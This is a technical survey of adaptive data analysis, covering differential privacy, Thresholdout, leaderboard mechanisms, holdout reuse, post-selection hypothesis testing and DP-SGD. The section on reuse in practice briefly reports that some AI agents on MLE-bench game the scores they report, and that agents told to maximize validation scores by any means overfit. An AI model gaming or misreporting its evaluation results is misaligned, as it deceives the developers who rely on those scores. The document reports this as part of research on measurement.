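Huh's algorithm relies on a known reference distribution. Without one, algorithms that answer about n² questions add random noise, and Cohen and colleagues asked whether this randomness is necessary. It isn't if the analyst has limited computing power, because an algorithm can extract a few random bits from the sample itself and stretch them into pseudorandom noise. But Cohen and colleagues proved, using ChatGPT, that if the analyst has unlimited computing power, every deterministic algorithm fails for some population after about n·log n questions.

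The attack is easiest to explain for an algorithm that uses only a query's values on the sample. The analyst lists every sample consistent with the answers so far and works out how the algorithm would respond to each. Suppose the possible records are the numbers from 1 to N, all equally likely, and consider the questions "is the record at most j?" For j = 0 the answer must be near 0 on almost every listed sample, and for j = N it must be near 1. Moving from j − 1 to j changes the answer only for the few samples that contain j. So for some j in between, about half the listed samples would lead to an answer above one half and the rest to a lower one. The analyst asks that question and uses the reply to rule out a constant fraction of the list. After about n·log N such questions, the analyst knows the sample. If the algorithm has b secret random bits, the attack in the general theorem takes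 about n·log n + b questions, so reaching n² questions requires about n² random bits.

Differential privacy, though, demands more than statistical accuracy does. It sets the noise by the largest change that any record could cause, even a record that almost never occurs. Jung and colleagues' proof shows that it would be enough for posterior means to stay close to population means. In 2023, Shenfeld and Ligett, in *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity*, found an exact formula for the distance between the two. For a record x, let K(x) be the probability of x under the posterior divided by its probability in the population. Then

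posterior mean − population mean = Cov(q(x), K(x)),

where x is a fresh record from the population. Pure privacy makes the covariance small by keeping K between e^(−ε) and e^ε for every record. But the covariance is also small if q itself varies little, or if K is far from 1 only for very rare records.

Using this formula, Shenfeld and Ligett proved that plain Gaussian noise does better than its privacy analysis implies. For queries with values in a range of width R and variance at most v, it needs about

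max(R/α, v/α²)·√k

records, while the privacy analysis requires R²·√k/α². For example, suppose the analyst asks about side effects that occur in one patient in a thousand, and wants an error of at most 0.01. The range is 1 and the variance is about 0.001, so the requirement drops from 10,000·√k to 100·√k. They also cover unbounded quantities whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The privacy analysis gives no guarantee for these, because a single record could change the average by any amount.

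An earlier method, from Feldman and Steinke in 2018, scales the noise to the variance of each query on the sample. Shenfeld and Ligett point out that its general guarantee covers only the expected error, which isn't enough for a high-probability bound.

Subsampling can replace the added noise. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) proved that answers generalize if each one depends on a random subsample and is only a few bits long. Each record is usually absent from the subsample, and a short answer can't reveal much about the records that are present. Fish and colleagues had subsampled only for speed and relied on Laplace noise and differential privacy for the guarantee. Blanc's method for statistical queries rounds values at random before subsampling, and its accuracy also improves when the variance is small.

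In 2019, Ligett and Shenfeld looked for the weakest condition that guarantees generalization. Their *local statistical stability* limits how far the posterior distribution of a record can move from the population distribution. Under certain assumptions, it is both necessary and sufficient for high-probability generalization. Outside very limited cases, a composition of steps that each satisfy the condition may not satisfy it, so the condition is hard to use for building an algorithm that answers a long series of questions.

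All of these guarantees for n² questions assume independent records. In *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) studied correlated records, but required each question's average on a fresh sample to be close to its expected value. They proved that even if this closeness is as good as for independent records, an algorithm that adds noise to sample averages can answer only about n questions. In their example, the sample consists of √n different records, each from a separate group and repeated √n times. A question about one group can change the sample average by at most 1/√n, so it meets the requirement. But the analyst has only √n different records to identify, and the attack takes about the square of that number of questions, which is n. They also used techniques from differential privacy to prove that adding noise is enough to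 answer nearly n questions.

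## Reusing a holdout set

Developers usually set some records aside as a *holdout set* and use them to measure a trained classifier's accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a single measurement. But many developers then change a setting, measure again, keep the change if the score rose, and repeat this for months. The holdout set is then the sample in an adaptive analysis, and exact scores on it make the voting attack possible.

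Unlike the analyst with adaptive questions, this developer has a separate training set that anyone may inspect freely. If a query's training average is already close to its population mean, the holdout set is needed only to confirm it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used this idea to design *Thresholdout*, an algorithm that uses up privacy budget only when a query's averages on the two sets differ by more than a threshold.

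### How Thresholdout works

Thresholdout takes a training set, a holdout set of n records, a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B. It begins by adding Laplace noise of scale 2σ to T. For each query with values in [0,1], it then does the following:

1. It computes the distance between the query's training average and its holdout average.
2. It compares this distance with the noisy threshold, after adding fresh Laplace noise of scale 4σ to the threshold.
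3. If the distance is smaller, it returns the training average.
4. If the distance is larger, it returns the holdout average plus Laplace noise of scale σ, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.

With a threshold of T = 0.04, Thresholdout usually returns 0.81 for a classifier that scores 0.81 on the training set and 0.80 on the holdout set, and leaves the budget unchanged. If the classifier scores 0.95 in training and 0.80 on the holdout set, Thresholdout returns a noisy version of 0.80 and reduces the budget by one unit. It stops returning answers once the budget is used up.

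The privacy guarantee covers only the holdout set. To see why agreement is free, take a series of queries that ends with the first charged one, and replace one holdout record. Every distance moves by at most 1/n. If the noise on the threshold had been 1/n larger, all the uncharged queries would still have stayed below it, however many there were. For Laplace noise of scale 2σ, such a shift changes the probability by a factor of at most e^(1/(2σn)). The last query must still exceed the raised threshold, which requires its own noise to be 2/n lower, and this costs the same factor again. Releasing the noisy holdout average costs e^(1/(σn)). The whole series therefore uses up 2/(σn) of ε, and the full budget uses

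ε = 2B/(σn), with δ = 0.

For large budgets, the refined composition rule gives √(32·B·ln(2/δ))/(σn) instead. The device in steps 2 and 3 is known as the *sparse vector technique*.

### What the theorem guarantees

By post-processing, each new query is the output of a private algorithm run on the holdout set, so its holdout average is probably close to its population mean. Let m be the total number of queries, and call a query overfitted if its training average is more than τ/2 from its population mean. Dwork and colleagues set T = 3τ/4 and σ = τ/(96·ln(4m/β)). With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is then within τ of the population mean for as long as fewer than B queries have been overfitted, provided that

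n ≥ 1536·B·ln(4m/β)/τ².

For an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, a thousand queries and a budget of 10, this comes to 17 million records. A million queries would take 28 million, but doubling the budget would double the requirement. A second version of the bound grows only with √B:

n ≈ ln(m/β)·√(B·ln(m/(βτ)))/τ², up to a constant.

(The paper's summary has a smaller logarithm under the root than its lemma gives.) The total number of queries can therefore be exponential in n, but the number of overfitted ones must stay below about n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) calls this quadratic limit a weakness and proposes a different mechanism for confirming hypotheses. With the published constants, the √B version is better only for budgets above about 24,000.

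The same paper contains a method without noise, *SparseValidate*, which answers yes/no questions about the holdout set and stops after B failures. Its guarantee comes from counting the possible series of answers. With m questions there are at most about m^B, each series determines the developer's next question, and the union bound covers them all. If the answers to failed queries also include a holdout average rounded to the nearest tenth, about 71,000 records are enough for the example in which Thresholdout needed 17 million. The number of records required by counting grows roughly in proportion to B, so privacy requires fewer only when B is very large.

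### The 2015 experiment

Dwork and colleagues tried Thresholdout on synthetic data with 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records. Each record had 10,000 features, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a label chosen by a coin flip, so every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%. The simulated analyst kept a feature if its correlation with the label had the same sign and a magnitude of at least 0.01 on both sets, where 0.01 is one standard deviation of the sampling error. The analyst then combined the k kept features with the strongest training correlations in an unweighted vote.

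With k = 500 and an ordinary holdout set, the classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout set. A short calculation gives the same figure. About 5% of pure-noise features, or 500 out of 10,000, pass both filters, and their correlations average about 0.015 in the direction of the vote. Together they shift the vote by a third of a standard deviation, enough to make it right 63% of the time.

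Thresholdout answers most questions about single features with the training correlation, so the analyst learns little about the holdout set and picks features almost entirely by their training correlations. By the same arithmetic, the resulting classifier correctly classifies about 70% of the training records but only about half of the holdout records. Because these accuracies differ so much, Thresholdout reports a value near 50%. Over 100 repetitions, the researchers found essentially no overfitting to the holdout set.

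In a second version, 20 of the features had a mean of 0.06 in the direction of the label. A vote of exactly those 20 would classify about 61% of new records correctly. The analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier, again without overfitting. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation would not have solved the original problem, because the analyst would still have used the same data to select the features and evaluate the classifier.

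The theorem does not cover this experiment. The features are unbounded, the noise was Gaussian, and its parameter of 0.01 is smaller than the proof requires. The threshold was 0.04, which corresponds to an error τ of 0.053 in the theorem. At that τ and n = 10,000, the privacy part of the proof requires σ to be at least 0.03 for a single charged query. About 47 noise features have two correlations that differ by more than 0.04 by chance, and a budget of 47 requires a σ of 1.4, which would make any answer too noisy to use. The accuracy part requires σ to be at most 0.00004. Meeting both conditions requires at least 7 million records for a budget of 1, or 345 million for a budget of 47. The smaller noise was enough in the experiment because the analyst followed one simple strategy.

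### Leaderboards

A public leaderboard scores many developers' submissions on the same holdout set. Blum and Hardt (2015) observed in *The Ladder* that a leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far. Their algorithm releases a new, rounded score when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best score.

Counting the possible histories explains why this works. If the margin and the rounding are both α, at most 1/α improvements are possible, so k submissions can lead to about (k/α)^(1/α) different histories. A union bound over these histories gives a sampling error of about √(ln(k/α)/(αn)). Setting this equal to α gives an error of about n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithms. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduces the error to n^(−0.4) with a randomized version. This exponent agrees with the bound of √k/α² records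 for k noisy answers, since replacing k with 1/α updates gives n = 1/α^2.5, or α = n^(−0.4). With 10,000 records, ignoring constants and logarithms, the randomized version reduces the error from 0.046 to 0.025, compared with 0.01 for a single classifier fixed in advance.

The limit on improvements applies to each participant separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant holds M accounts, M/α³ records are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

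Leaderboards with several criteria are harder to protect. Many benchmarks for language models report a score for each task and let users choose how to weight the tasks. Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that, for a fixed accuracy and a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size grows only with log k. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant times log k, it grows with √k, as it does for arbitrary adaptive questions. This is because the number of models that can take the lead one after another, each by a clear margin under some weighting, can be exponential in the number of criteria, and each new leader's score can encode the answer to an arbitrary question.

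Their algorithm, *Frontier Ladder*, extends Thresholdout's idea to this setting. It uses a noisy threshold to test whether a submission beats everything kept so far under at least one weighting. It releases the submission's scores, with Gaussian noise, only if the submission passes, so the privacy loss depends mainly on the number of these updates.

### Whether reuse does harm in practice

Developers have reused some public test sets for a decade or more, mostly seeing exact scores, and this seems to have done little harm. In 2018 and 2019 Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, by repeating the original procedures. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, mostly because the new photographs differed from the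 old ones, and that the models kept their order. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle and found little evidence of serious overfitting.

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect with 36,000 trained models. They drew 30 random settings for each model and chose the best on either a validation set or the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on small language tasks. Giving this advantage to one model at a time moved 18 of 40 models up the rankings, but giving it to all of them moved only two up. However, random search doesn't use earlier scores to choose new settings, so this is selection from a fixed list, which is much milder than adaptive tuning.

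Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, let agents based on the language model Claude tune models adaptively on eight datasets, using exact validation scores for up to several hundred rounds. Validation and holdout performance stayed close. The researchers attribute this to successful strategies being short. When a fresh agent received only the training data and a 32-token summary of a strategy, it came within 5% of the original performance, or exceeded it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. So few summaries of that length are possible that the union bound limits how much the fresh agent's model can overfit.

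Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, found more errors, though small ones. A language model proposed changes to a classifier for 200 rounds, and the researchers compared rules that used a fixed evaluation set of 2,000 records to decide which changes to adopt. Under the worst rule, 20.7% of the adopted changes brought no improvement on separate data. The evaluation set overstated the final gain by at most half a percentage point, while the best rules gained about 7 points. Their method, REUSE, reveals to the proposer only which change it adopted, if any, and divides the permitted error among all possible histories of such decisions. It adopted no false improvements, but its final gain of 7.02 points was no better than the 7.04 points from taking the best candidate each round.

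Results from MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions for AI agents, are less reassuring. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which choosing each agent's final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of the difference comes from agents that game the scores they report. The comparison also overstates the harm of selecting by validation score, because picking the highest test score benefits from luck on the test set.

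Deliberate attacks on a reused holdout set can easily succeed. Allouah and Duchi attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks with a version of the voting attack. Each submission used a random rule to choose which of two existing models answered each prompt, and a final submission took a majority vote of the rules that had done well. The leaderboard revealed a submission's task scores only if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. After 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, the final one ranked first on the reused data in 95% of trials. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, this happened in 48% of trials, and on one benchmark in fewer than 1%. The final submission never ranked first on held-out data.

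These results can support two positions. The first is that benchmarks need worst-case protection, because companies profit from high rankings, agents can submit thousands of times, and an attacker needs to know nothing about the test data beyond the feedback. The second is that ordinary developers don't need it, because they respond mainly to clear improvements and so behave much as if a Ladder were in place, while the full guarantee requires millions of records. Allouah and Duchi's theorem weakens the second position for benchmarks with many criteria, though they leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. For a single score and a developer who isn't trying to cheat, the evidence favors the second position.

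An agent's incentives and its access to the validation data can change this quickly. When Bertran and colleagues gave the same kind of agent the validation records themselves and told it to maximize the validation score by any means, its validation score was more than 10% better than its holdout score at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

Hidden holdout sets are common. The language benchmark GLUE keeps its test labels on a server, for example, and Kaggle ranks final entries on separate data. Hiding the labels is a weaker protection than differential privacy, because exact scores still reveal information about them. It can also lead developers to reuse the public validation set instead, and Fregonara and colleagues list well-known models whose developers both tuned and reported results on that set. Researchers have tested restricted feedback using Thresholdout on synthetic data, the Ladder on submission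 files from a past Kaggle competition, and REUSE on a public dataset. These experiments don't show whether any running benchmark uses such a mechanism.

Developers may lose very little by adding some protection. Bertran and colleagues also ran their agents with a one-bit Ladder, which revealed only whether each model beat the previous best. Counting the possible histories shows that, with 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation records, the error is at most 4.7 percentage points with 95% confidence. On all eight datasets, these agents did at least as well on the holdout set as the agents that saw exact scores.

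## Testing a hypothesis that was chosen privately

Many studies report a p-value instead of an estimate. The analyst states a *null hypothesis*, such as "this attribute has a population mean of 1/2", and computes a test statistic from the sample. The *p-value* is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. If the null hypothesis is true and the analyst chose the test in advance, the p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An analyst who rejects the hypothesis whenever p ≤ 0.05 therefore makes a *false discovery* in at most 5% of samples.

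This no longer holds if the analyst used the same sample to choose the test. In the earlier example with a million coin-flip attributes, 577 of 1,000 people had the most common one. Its p-value is below one in a million, although in the population it is exactly as common as the others.

The earlier bounds on the generalization gap don't solve this problem, because a p-value can't have low sensitivity, as *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) points out. If a statistic changes by at most Δ when one record changes, its variance over n independent records is at most nΔ²/4. A p-value that is uniformly distributed under the null hypothesis has variance 1/12, so Δ must be at least 1/√(3n). For 10,000 records that is 0.0058, or 58 times the sensitivity of an average of values between 0 and 1. With this Δ, Bassily and colleagues'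 limit of 18εΔn is at least 10ε√n. Their theorem also requires ε√n to be above 1, so the limit is always above 10 and doesn't constrain a p-value, which never exceeds 1.

### Unlikely events stay unlikely

A theorem in the first paper by Dwork and colleagues covers p-values because it applies to any kind of mistake. For each possible output y, let R(y) be the set of samples on which y would be a mistake. If y is a test of a true null hypothesis, R(y) contains the samples on which the test's p-value falls below the threshold. If the null hypothesis is false, R(y) is empty.

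Suppose that for every fixed y, a random sample falls into R(y) with probability at most β. Let Y be the output of an (ε, 0)-private algorithm run on n independent records. If ε ≤ √(ln(1/β)/(2n)), then

Pr[ S ∈ R(Y) ] ≤ 3√β.

The number of possible outputs doesn't matter. To keep the probability of a false discovery at 0.05, the analyst needs to lower the p-value threshold β from 0.05 to 0.00028. With 10,000 records, ε can then be as large as 0.020.

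The proof fixes an output y and looks at

g(S) = ln( Pr[Y = y | S] / Pr[Y = y] ).

By Bayes' rule, the probability of each sample S given that the algorithm returned y is e^g(S) times its prior probability. So the proof has to show that g is rarely large.

Privacy implies that replacing one record changes g by at most ε. The expected value of g is at most 0, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and Pr[Y = y | S] averages to Pr[Y = y]. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality from averages to any function of independent records with limited sensitivity. It gives

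Pr[ g(S) ≥ t ] ≤ exp( −2t²/(nε²) ).

With 10,000 records and ε = 0.01, g could be as large as nε = 100, but it exceeds 2 in fewer than 0.04% of samples because the effects of the individual records mostly cancel.

The last step groups the samples in R(y) by their value of g. Samples with a large g become much more likely once the output is known, but they are originally rare. The condition on ε ensures that, as g grows, their original probability falls faster than e^g rises. Summing over the groups gives at most 3√β for each y, and therefore also for the output Y.

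### Max-information and the corrected threshold

This theorem gives the same bound for every ε below its limit, so an analyst who uses a much smaller ε gains nothing. In the paper that introduced Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues replaced it with a more flexible one. They defined the *β-approximate max-information* between the sample S and the output Y. With natural logarithms, it is the smallest k such that every event O satisfies

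Pr[ (S, Y) ∈ O ] ≤ e^k · Pr[ (S\*, Y) ∈ O ] + β,

where S\* is a fresh sample that has nothing to do with Y. In words, dependence on the sample makes any event at most e^k times as likely, apart from a remainder β. Post-processing can't increase k. The same argument with McDiarmid's inequality shows that for an (ε, 0)-private algorithm and n independent records, k is at most

ε²n/2 + ε·√(n·ln(2/β)/2).

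Rogers and colleagues turn this into a rule for p-values. Let O be the event that the null hypothesis is true and the p-value is at most γ. If the test didn't depend on the sample, this event would have probability at most γ. For a privately chosen test, the probability is at most e^k·γ + β. To keep false discoveries at a level α, the analyst therefore rejects the null hypothesis only if the p-value is at most

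γ = (α − β) / e^k.

With n = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.01, the first term of the bound is 0.5 and the second is √(ln(200)/2), or 1.63. Their sum is k = 2.13, so the factor e^k is 8.4. A test at the 0.05 level then needs a threshold of (0.05 − 0.01)/8.4, or 0.0048. The best choice of β raises the threshold only to 0.0049.

In 2026 Lampert and colleagues lowered the bound on k to

ε²n/8 + ε·√(n·ln(1/β)/2).

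In the example, the factor falls from 8.4 to 5.2 and the threshold rises from 0.0048 to 0.0077. The improvement is much larger when ε²n is large, because the first term then matters more. The table shows this for a one-sided test of whether more than half of a population has an attribute. Its last column gives the share of the sample that must have the attribute for the test to reject the null hypothesis.

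| 10,000 records, 5% false discoveries, β = 0.01 | Threshold | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test fixed in advance | 0.05 | 50.8% |
| Private choice, ε = 0.01, Dwork and colleagues | 0.0048 | 51.3% |
| Private choice, ε = 0.01, Lampert and colleagues | 0.0077 | 51.2% |
| Private choice, ε = 0.05, Dwork and colleagues | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 53.2% |
| Private choice, ε = 0.05, Lampert and colleagues | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 52.4% |
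| Best of a million, Bonferroni correction | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 52.7% |
| Choice on one half, test on the other half | 0.05 | 51.2% |

At ε = 0.01 the correction is mild, but the selection is weak. Suppose, as before, that one of the million attributes has a population mean of 0.6. With 10,000 records, the exponential mechanism selects this attribute only about 150 times in a million at ε = 0.01, and almost every time at ε = 0.05. Although the p-value threshold at ε = 0.05 is tiny, p-values fall so quickly as the effect grows that an attribute shared by 60% of the sample passes easily.

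The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of hypotheses. At ε = 0.05, the older bound is stricter than Bonferroni unless the algorithm chooses among more than a billion hypotheses. The newer bound is less strict than Bonferroni when there are about 56,000 hypotheses or more. Private selection also works when nobody can list the hypotheses in advance.

When an analyst makes a single choice and then runs a single test, splitting the sample is hard to improve on, because the analyst can search the first half without restriction. Private selection becomes more useful when the analyst chooses further tests based on many earlier results.

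In such a series, the guarantee doesn't cover tests that the analyst chooses after seeing an exact p-value, because an exact p-value isn't private. If the analyst learns only whether an exact test passed, the answer can lead to at most two different next tests, so halving the threshold for the next one is enough. For longer series, Rogers and colleagues point to private versions of common hypothesis tests, whose results can safely guide later choices.

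### Approximate privacy

Many of those private tests use Gaussian noise, so they have a positive δ. Allowing a positive δ also lets an analyst use the refined composition rule and so run quadratically more tests for the same correction.

Rogers and colleagues extended the max-information bound to this case. For independent records, they proved that k is at most of order ε²n + n·√(δ/ε). Liu and colleagues restate the theorem in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* with a remainder of

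e^(−ε²n) + c·n·√(δ/ε),

for an unspecified constant c. At n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the first term alone is 0.37, so the theorem can't correct a test at the 0.05 level. The analyst could apply it with a larger ε, but would still not know the constants.

The 2026 bound of Lampert and colleagues also has explicit constants for positive δ. It uses β − nδ in place of β and adds a term slightly larger than nδ/(β − nδ). With 10,000 records and ε = 0.01, the threshold remains 0.0077 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. At δ = 10⁻⁶ it falls to 0.0025, even with the best choice of β, because nδ is 0.01 and takes up a fifth of the permitted false discoveries.

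The same paper also has a theorem for Gaussian noise that avoids the conversion to ε and δ. Suppose the analyst sees one average from 10,000 records, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.014, and then chooses a test. With β = 0.01, the p-value threshold is 0.0018. Laplace noise with the same standard deviation corresponds to ε = 0.01 and δ = 0. The threshold is then 0.0077, so the correction for one released number is milder with Laplace noise.

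Independence of the records also matters more when δ is positive. Under pure privacy, k is at most εn for any distribution of samples, even one with correlated records, because any two samples differ in at most n records. This bound is large, but it lets the analyst combine steps in any order. The values of k and the remainders still add up, even though the records are no longer independent once the analyst has seen an earlier output. Approximate privacy has no comparable bound for correlated records.

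Rogers and colleagues demonstrate this with two algorithms that together publish the entire sample. The first outputs a short list of check digits from an error-correcting code. Many samples have the same check digits, but any two of them differ in many records. The second algorithm receives the check digits and finds the sample nearest to its input that matches them. It always publishes this sample if the input itself matches. Otherwise, the probability of publishing it falls gradually with its distance from the input, reaching zero well before another match is nearer. For any fixed check digits, changing one record only slightly changes these probabilities, so the second algorithm is (ε, δ)-private. But the real sample always matches its own check digits, so the algorithm always publishes it.

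An approximately private step is therefore safe only if it comes first, while the records are still independent. Any steps whose max-information bounds hold for all distributions can come after it.

### Guarantees that fail in combination

The check digits show that an earlier output can undermine a later private step. Weaker guarantees can fail in the same way even when every algorithm meets them on its own. *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization* (Nissim, Smith and colleagues, 2018) studies one such guarantee, called *post hoc generalization*. An algorithm satisfies it if, except with small probability, nobody who sees the output can find a function with a large gap. This is what an analyst wants from a single output, and private algorithms with suitable parameters provide it. But several algorithms that each satisfy it can together reveal the whole sample.

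Suppose the sample has 10,000 records, each of 67 random bits, so almost certainly no two are equal. One algorithm publishes the first 100 records. These make up only 1% of the sample, so an analyst who knows them can raise a sample average by about 0.01 beyond the usual sampling error.

Another algorithm publishes an encrypted message. The first 100 records can appear in 100! different orders, so their order can serve as a secret key of about 525 bits. The algorithm writes this order as a number r, writes the next seven records as a number m, and publishes

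m + r, modulo 100!.

Since the records are independent draws, every order is equally likely, whichever records are in the sample. The published number is therefore uniformly random and independent of the set of records. An analyst who sees only this number can choose any test that ignores the order of the records and use the ordinary threshold of 0.05.

An analyst who sees both outputs knows the first 100 records and their order, and can subtract r to get the next seven records. Another algorithm can use the order of these 107 records to encrypt the next batch, and so on. After roughly forty encrypted messages, the analyst has all 10,000 records and can write down the memorizing predicate.

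In general, the number of algorithms needed grows only with the logarithm of n. If the condition protects only against analysts with limited computing power, two algorithms are enough, because a pseudorandom generator can stretch the key enough to cover all the remaining records.

Neither kind of algorithm is private, because replacing one of the first 100 records always changes the published list, and replacing one of the next seven always changes the encrypted message. Nissim and colleagues note that the error parameters of private algorithms grow at most linearly with the number of steps, whereas under post hoc generalization alone they can grow exponentially. Some conditions other than differential privacy do compose, such as the one in *Typical Stability* by Bassily and Freund (2016), which also allows correlated records.

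### Mutual information and maximal leakage

A bound on mutual information limits the average gap, but it protects a p-value much less than a bound on max-information does. For independent records, an (ε, 0)-private algorithm has mutual information of at most about ε²n/2 nats, or 0.5 nats in the running example. An algorithm that isn't private can stay within this limit and still make serious errors. Suppose it picks one of a million coin-flip attributes at random in 95% of runs, and the one with the smallest p-value in the other 5%. Its mutual information is 0.49 nats. When it picks the smallest p-value, that p-value is below one in a million about 63% of the time.

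The inequalities of Liu, Fan and Gündüz give a safe threshold. Suppose a false discovery has probability p, and would have probability q if the hypothesis were independent of the sample. The KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions with these probabilities can't exceed the mutual information between the hypothesis and the sample. If the mutual information is 0.5 nats, keeping p to 0.05 requires a threshold of 9 × 10⁻⁷. A max-information bound allows a threshold of 0.0077 for the same private algorithm, because it also limits how unevenly the dependence can be spread over different runs.

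Maximal leakage, L, bounds the probability of any event without a remainder. For p-values, the threshold becomes α·e^(−L). The standard bound for an (ε, 0)-private algorithm is

L ≤ εn,

which is 100 in the example and makes the threshold uselessly small. In their 2026 paper on typicality, Liu and colleagues prove that if each record has only v possible values, then

L ≤ (v − 1)·ln( e·(εn + 1) ).

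This holds for ε between 1/n and 1 and for algorithms that ignore the order of the records. For yes/no records, it lowers the bound from 100 to 5.6 and gives a threshold of 0.00018.

Apart from the order of its records, a sample of yes/no records is fully described by its number of yeses. The proof divides the possible counts into 100 blocks. Samples in the same block differ in at most about 100 records, so at ε = 0.01 their output probabilities differ by a factor of at most e. The leakage is then at most 1 plus the natural logarithm of the number of blocks, or 1 + ln 100.

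Part of this improvement comes from there being only 10,001 possible counts, which limits the leakage of any algorithm that ignores the order of the records to at most 9.2, even if the algorithm isn't private. The new bound also gets worse quickly as records become more detailed. In the example, it is smaller than εn only if a record has at most 18 possible values, and five yes/no attributes per person already give 32.

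However small a positive δ is, mutual information and maximal leakage can be infinite, as they are for the block leaker. Approximate max-information remains finite because its remainder covers these rare leaks. Liu, Fan and Gündüz found that, of the measures they considered, only the *hockey-stick divergence* has a useful bound in terms of ε and δ. This divergence is the remainder in their bound on large gaps, and they proved that bounding it is equivalent to bounding approximate max-information.

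## Models trained with differential privacy

A neural network can have more parameters than training records, which lets it memorize much of its data. Developers can prevent this by limiting how much each record affects every update of the parameters, and by adding noise. The trained model is then a private output, and by post-processing so is the function that gives each record the model's loss on it. The sample average of this function is the training loss. Its population mean is the expected loss on a new record, which developers estimate with a separate test set. The bounds on the generalization gap therefore apply to the difference between training and test loss, as long as the loss lies between 0 and 1, as an error rate does. (Developers of language models usually measure the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next word. It has no upper limit, so the bounds cover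 only a capped version of it.)

### Clipped, noisy gradients

The standard method is *differentially private stochastic gradient descent*, or DP-SGD. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave it its usual form. Each training step works as follows:

1. Every record enters the batch independently with probability q.
2. For each record in the batch, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in parameter space that increases the loss fastest.
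3. It *clips* each gradient, scaling it down to length C if it is longer.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC to every coordinate, divides by the expected batch size and moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

Clipping ensures that adding or removing a record changes the sum of the gradients by at most C. Otherwise, an unusual record could have an arbitrarily large gradient, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it.

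If everyone knew which records were in the batch, one step would be an ordinary release with Gaussian noise. But a given record is usually absent, and an observer can't tell when it is present. This makes each step much more private. To add up the steps, Abadi and colleagues developed the *moments accountant*. For each positive λ, it calculates the logarithm of the expected value of exp(λ × privacy loss). These logarithms add up over the steps, and Markov's inequality turns their total M(λ) into a guarantee with

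ε = (M(λ) + ln(1/δ)) / λ.

The accountant uses whichever λ gives the smallest ε. When q is small, each step adds about λ(λ+1)q²/(2σ²) to M(λ). With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, M(λ) is about 0.031·λ(λ+1). At δ = 10⁻⁵ the best λ is 19, which gives an ε of about 1.23. Abadi and colleagues calculate 1.26 by numerical integration, whereas the refined composition rule gives 9.34.

### Private learners

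Privacy also gives a short proof that an algorithm learns. An *(α, β)-PAC learner* (for "probably approximately correct") outputs, with probability at least 1 − β, a predictor whose population error is within α of the best in a given class. Suppose that an algorithm's training error is within α of the lowest in the class, except with probability β. Nissim and Stemmer show that it is a (2α, 2β)-PAC learner if it is also private with

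ε = α/13 and δ = αβ/(26·ln(12/α)),

and has at least (676/α²)·ln(74/(αβ)) records. Privacy limits the gap to α, again except with probability β, so both the errors and the failure probabilities add up. (This is exact if some predictor in the class makes no errors. Otherwise the sampling error of the best predictor adds a little.)

For α = β = 0.05, this requires ε = 0.0038, δ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.8 million records. If the class has a million predictors and one of them is perfect, the exponential mechanism easily meets the condition on training error. But an ordinary union bound gives the same final guarantee with about 150 records and no privacy. Because the training error is close to zero here, the multiplicative bound on the average error also requires far fewer records, about 8,000 for the exponential mechanism at ε = 1.

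Nissim and Stemmer's argument doesn't require counting the possible predictors, so in principle it covers a neural network. In practice, training the network would need too much noise. In Abadi and colleagues' example, an ε of 0.0038 corresponds to a σ of about 1,200. With an expected batch of 600 records, the noise in each coordinate would be twice as large as the longest possible average gradient.

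The same argument shows that if a class has no private learner, then no private algorithm with such parameters can reliably reach low training error on it. This can happen even for a very simple class, such as the predicates "is this income at most t?", with t any real number. Their VC dimension is 1, so they are easy to learn without privacy, but their *Littlestone dimension* is infinite. This is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible guesser, who sees records one at a time and predicts each label before learning it. Here the adversary can force mistakes forever, because it can always name another income between the remaining candidates for t. Moran and Yan (2026) explain in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* that a class has an approximately private learner exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite.

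On the order of d·log d records are provably enough to learn a class of Littlestone dimension d with differential privacy. The first general bound was doubly exponential in d. The algorithm is an exponential mechanism that takes its options from the sample and gives simpler options a bonus. Changing one record may remove an option, and the small probability of choosing such an option counts towards δ.

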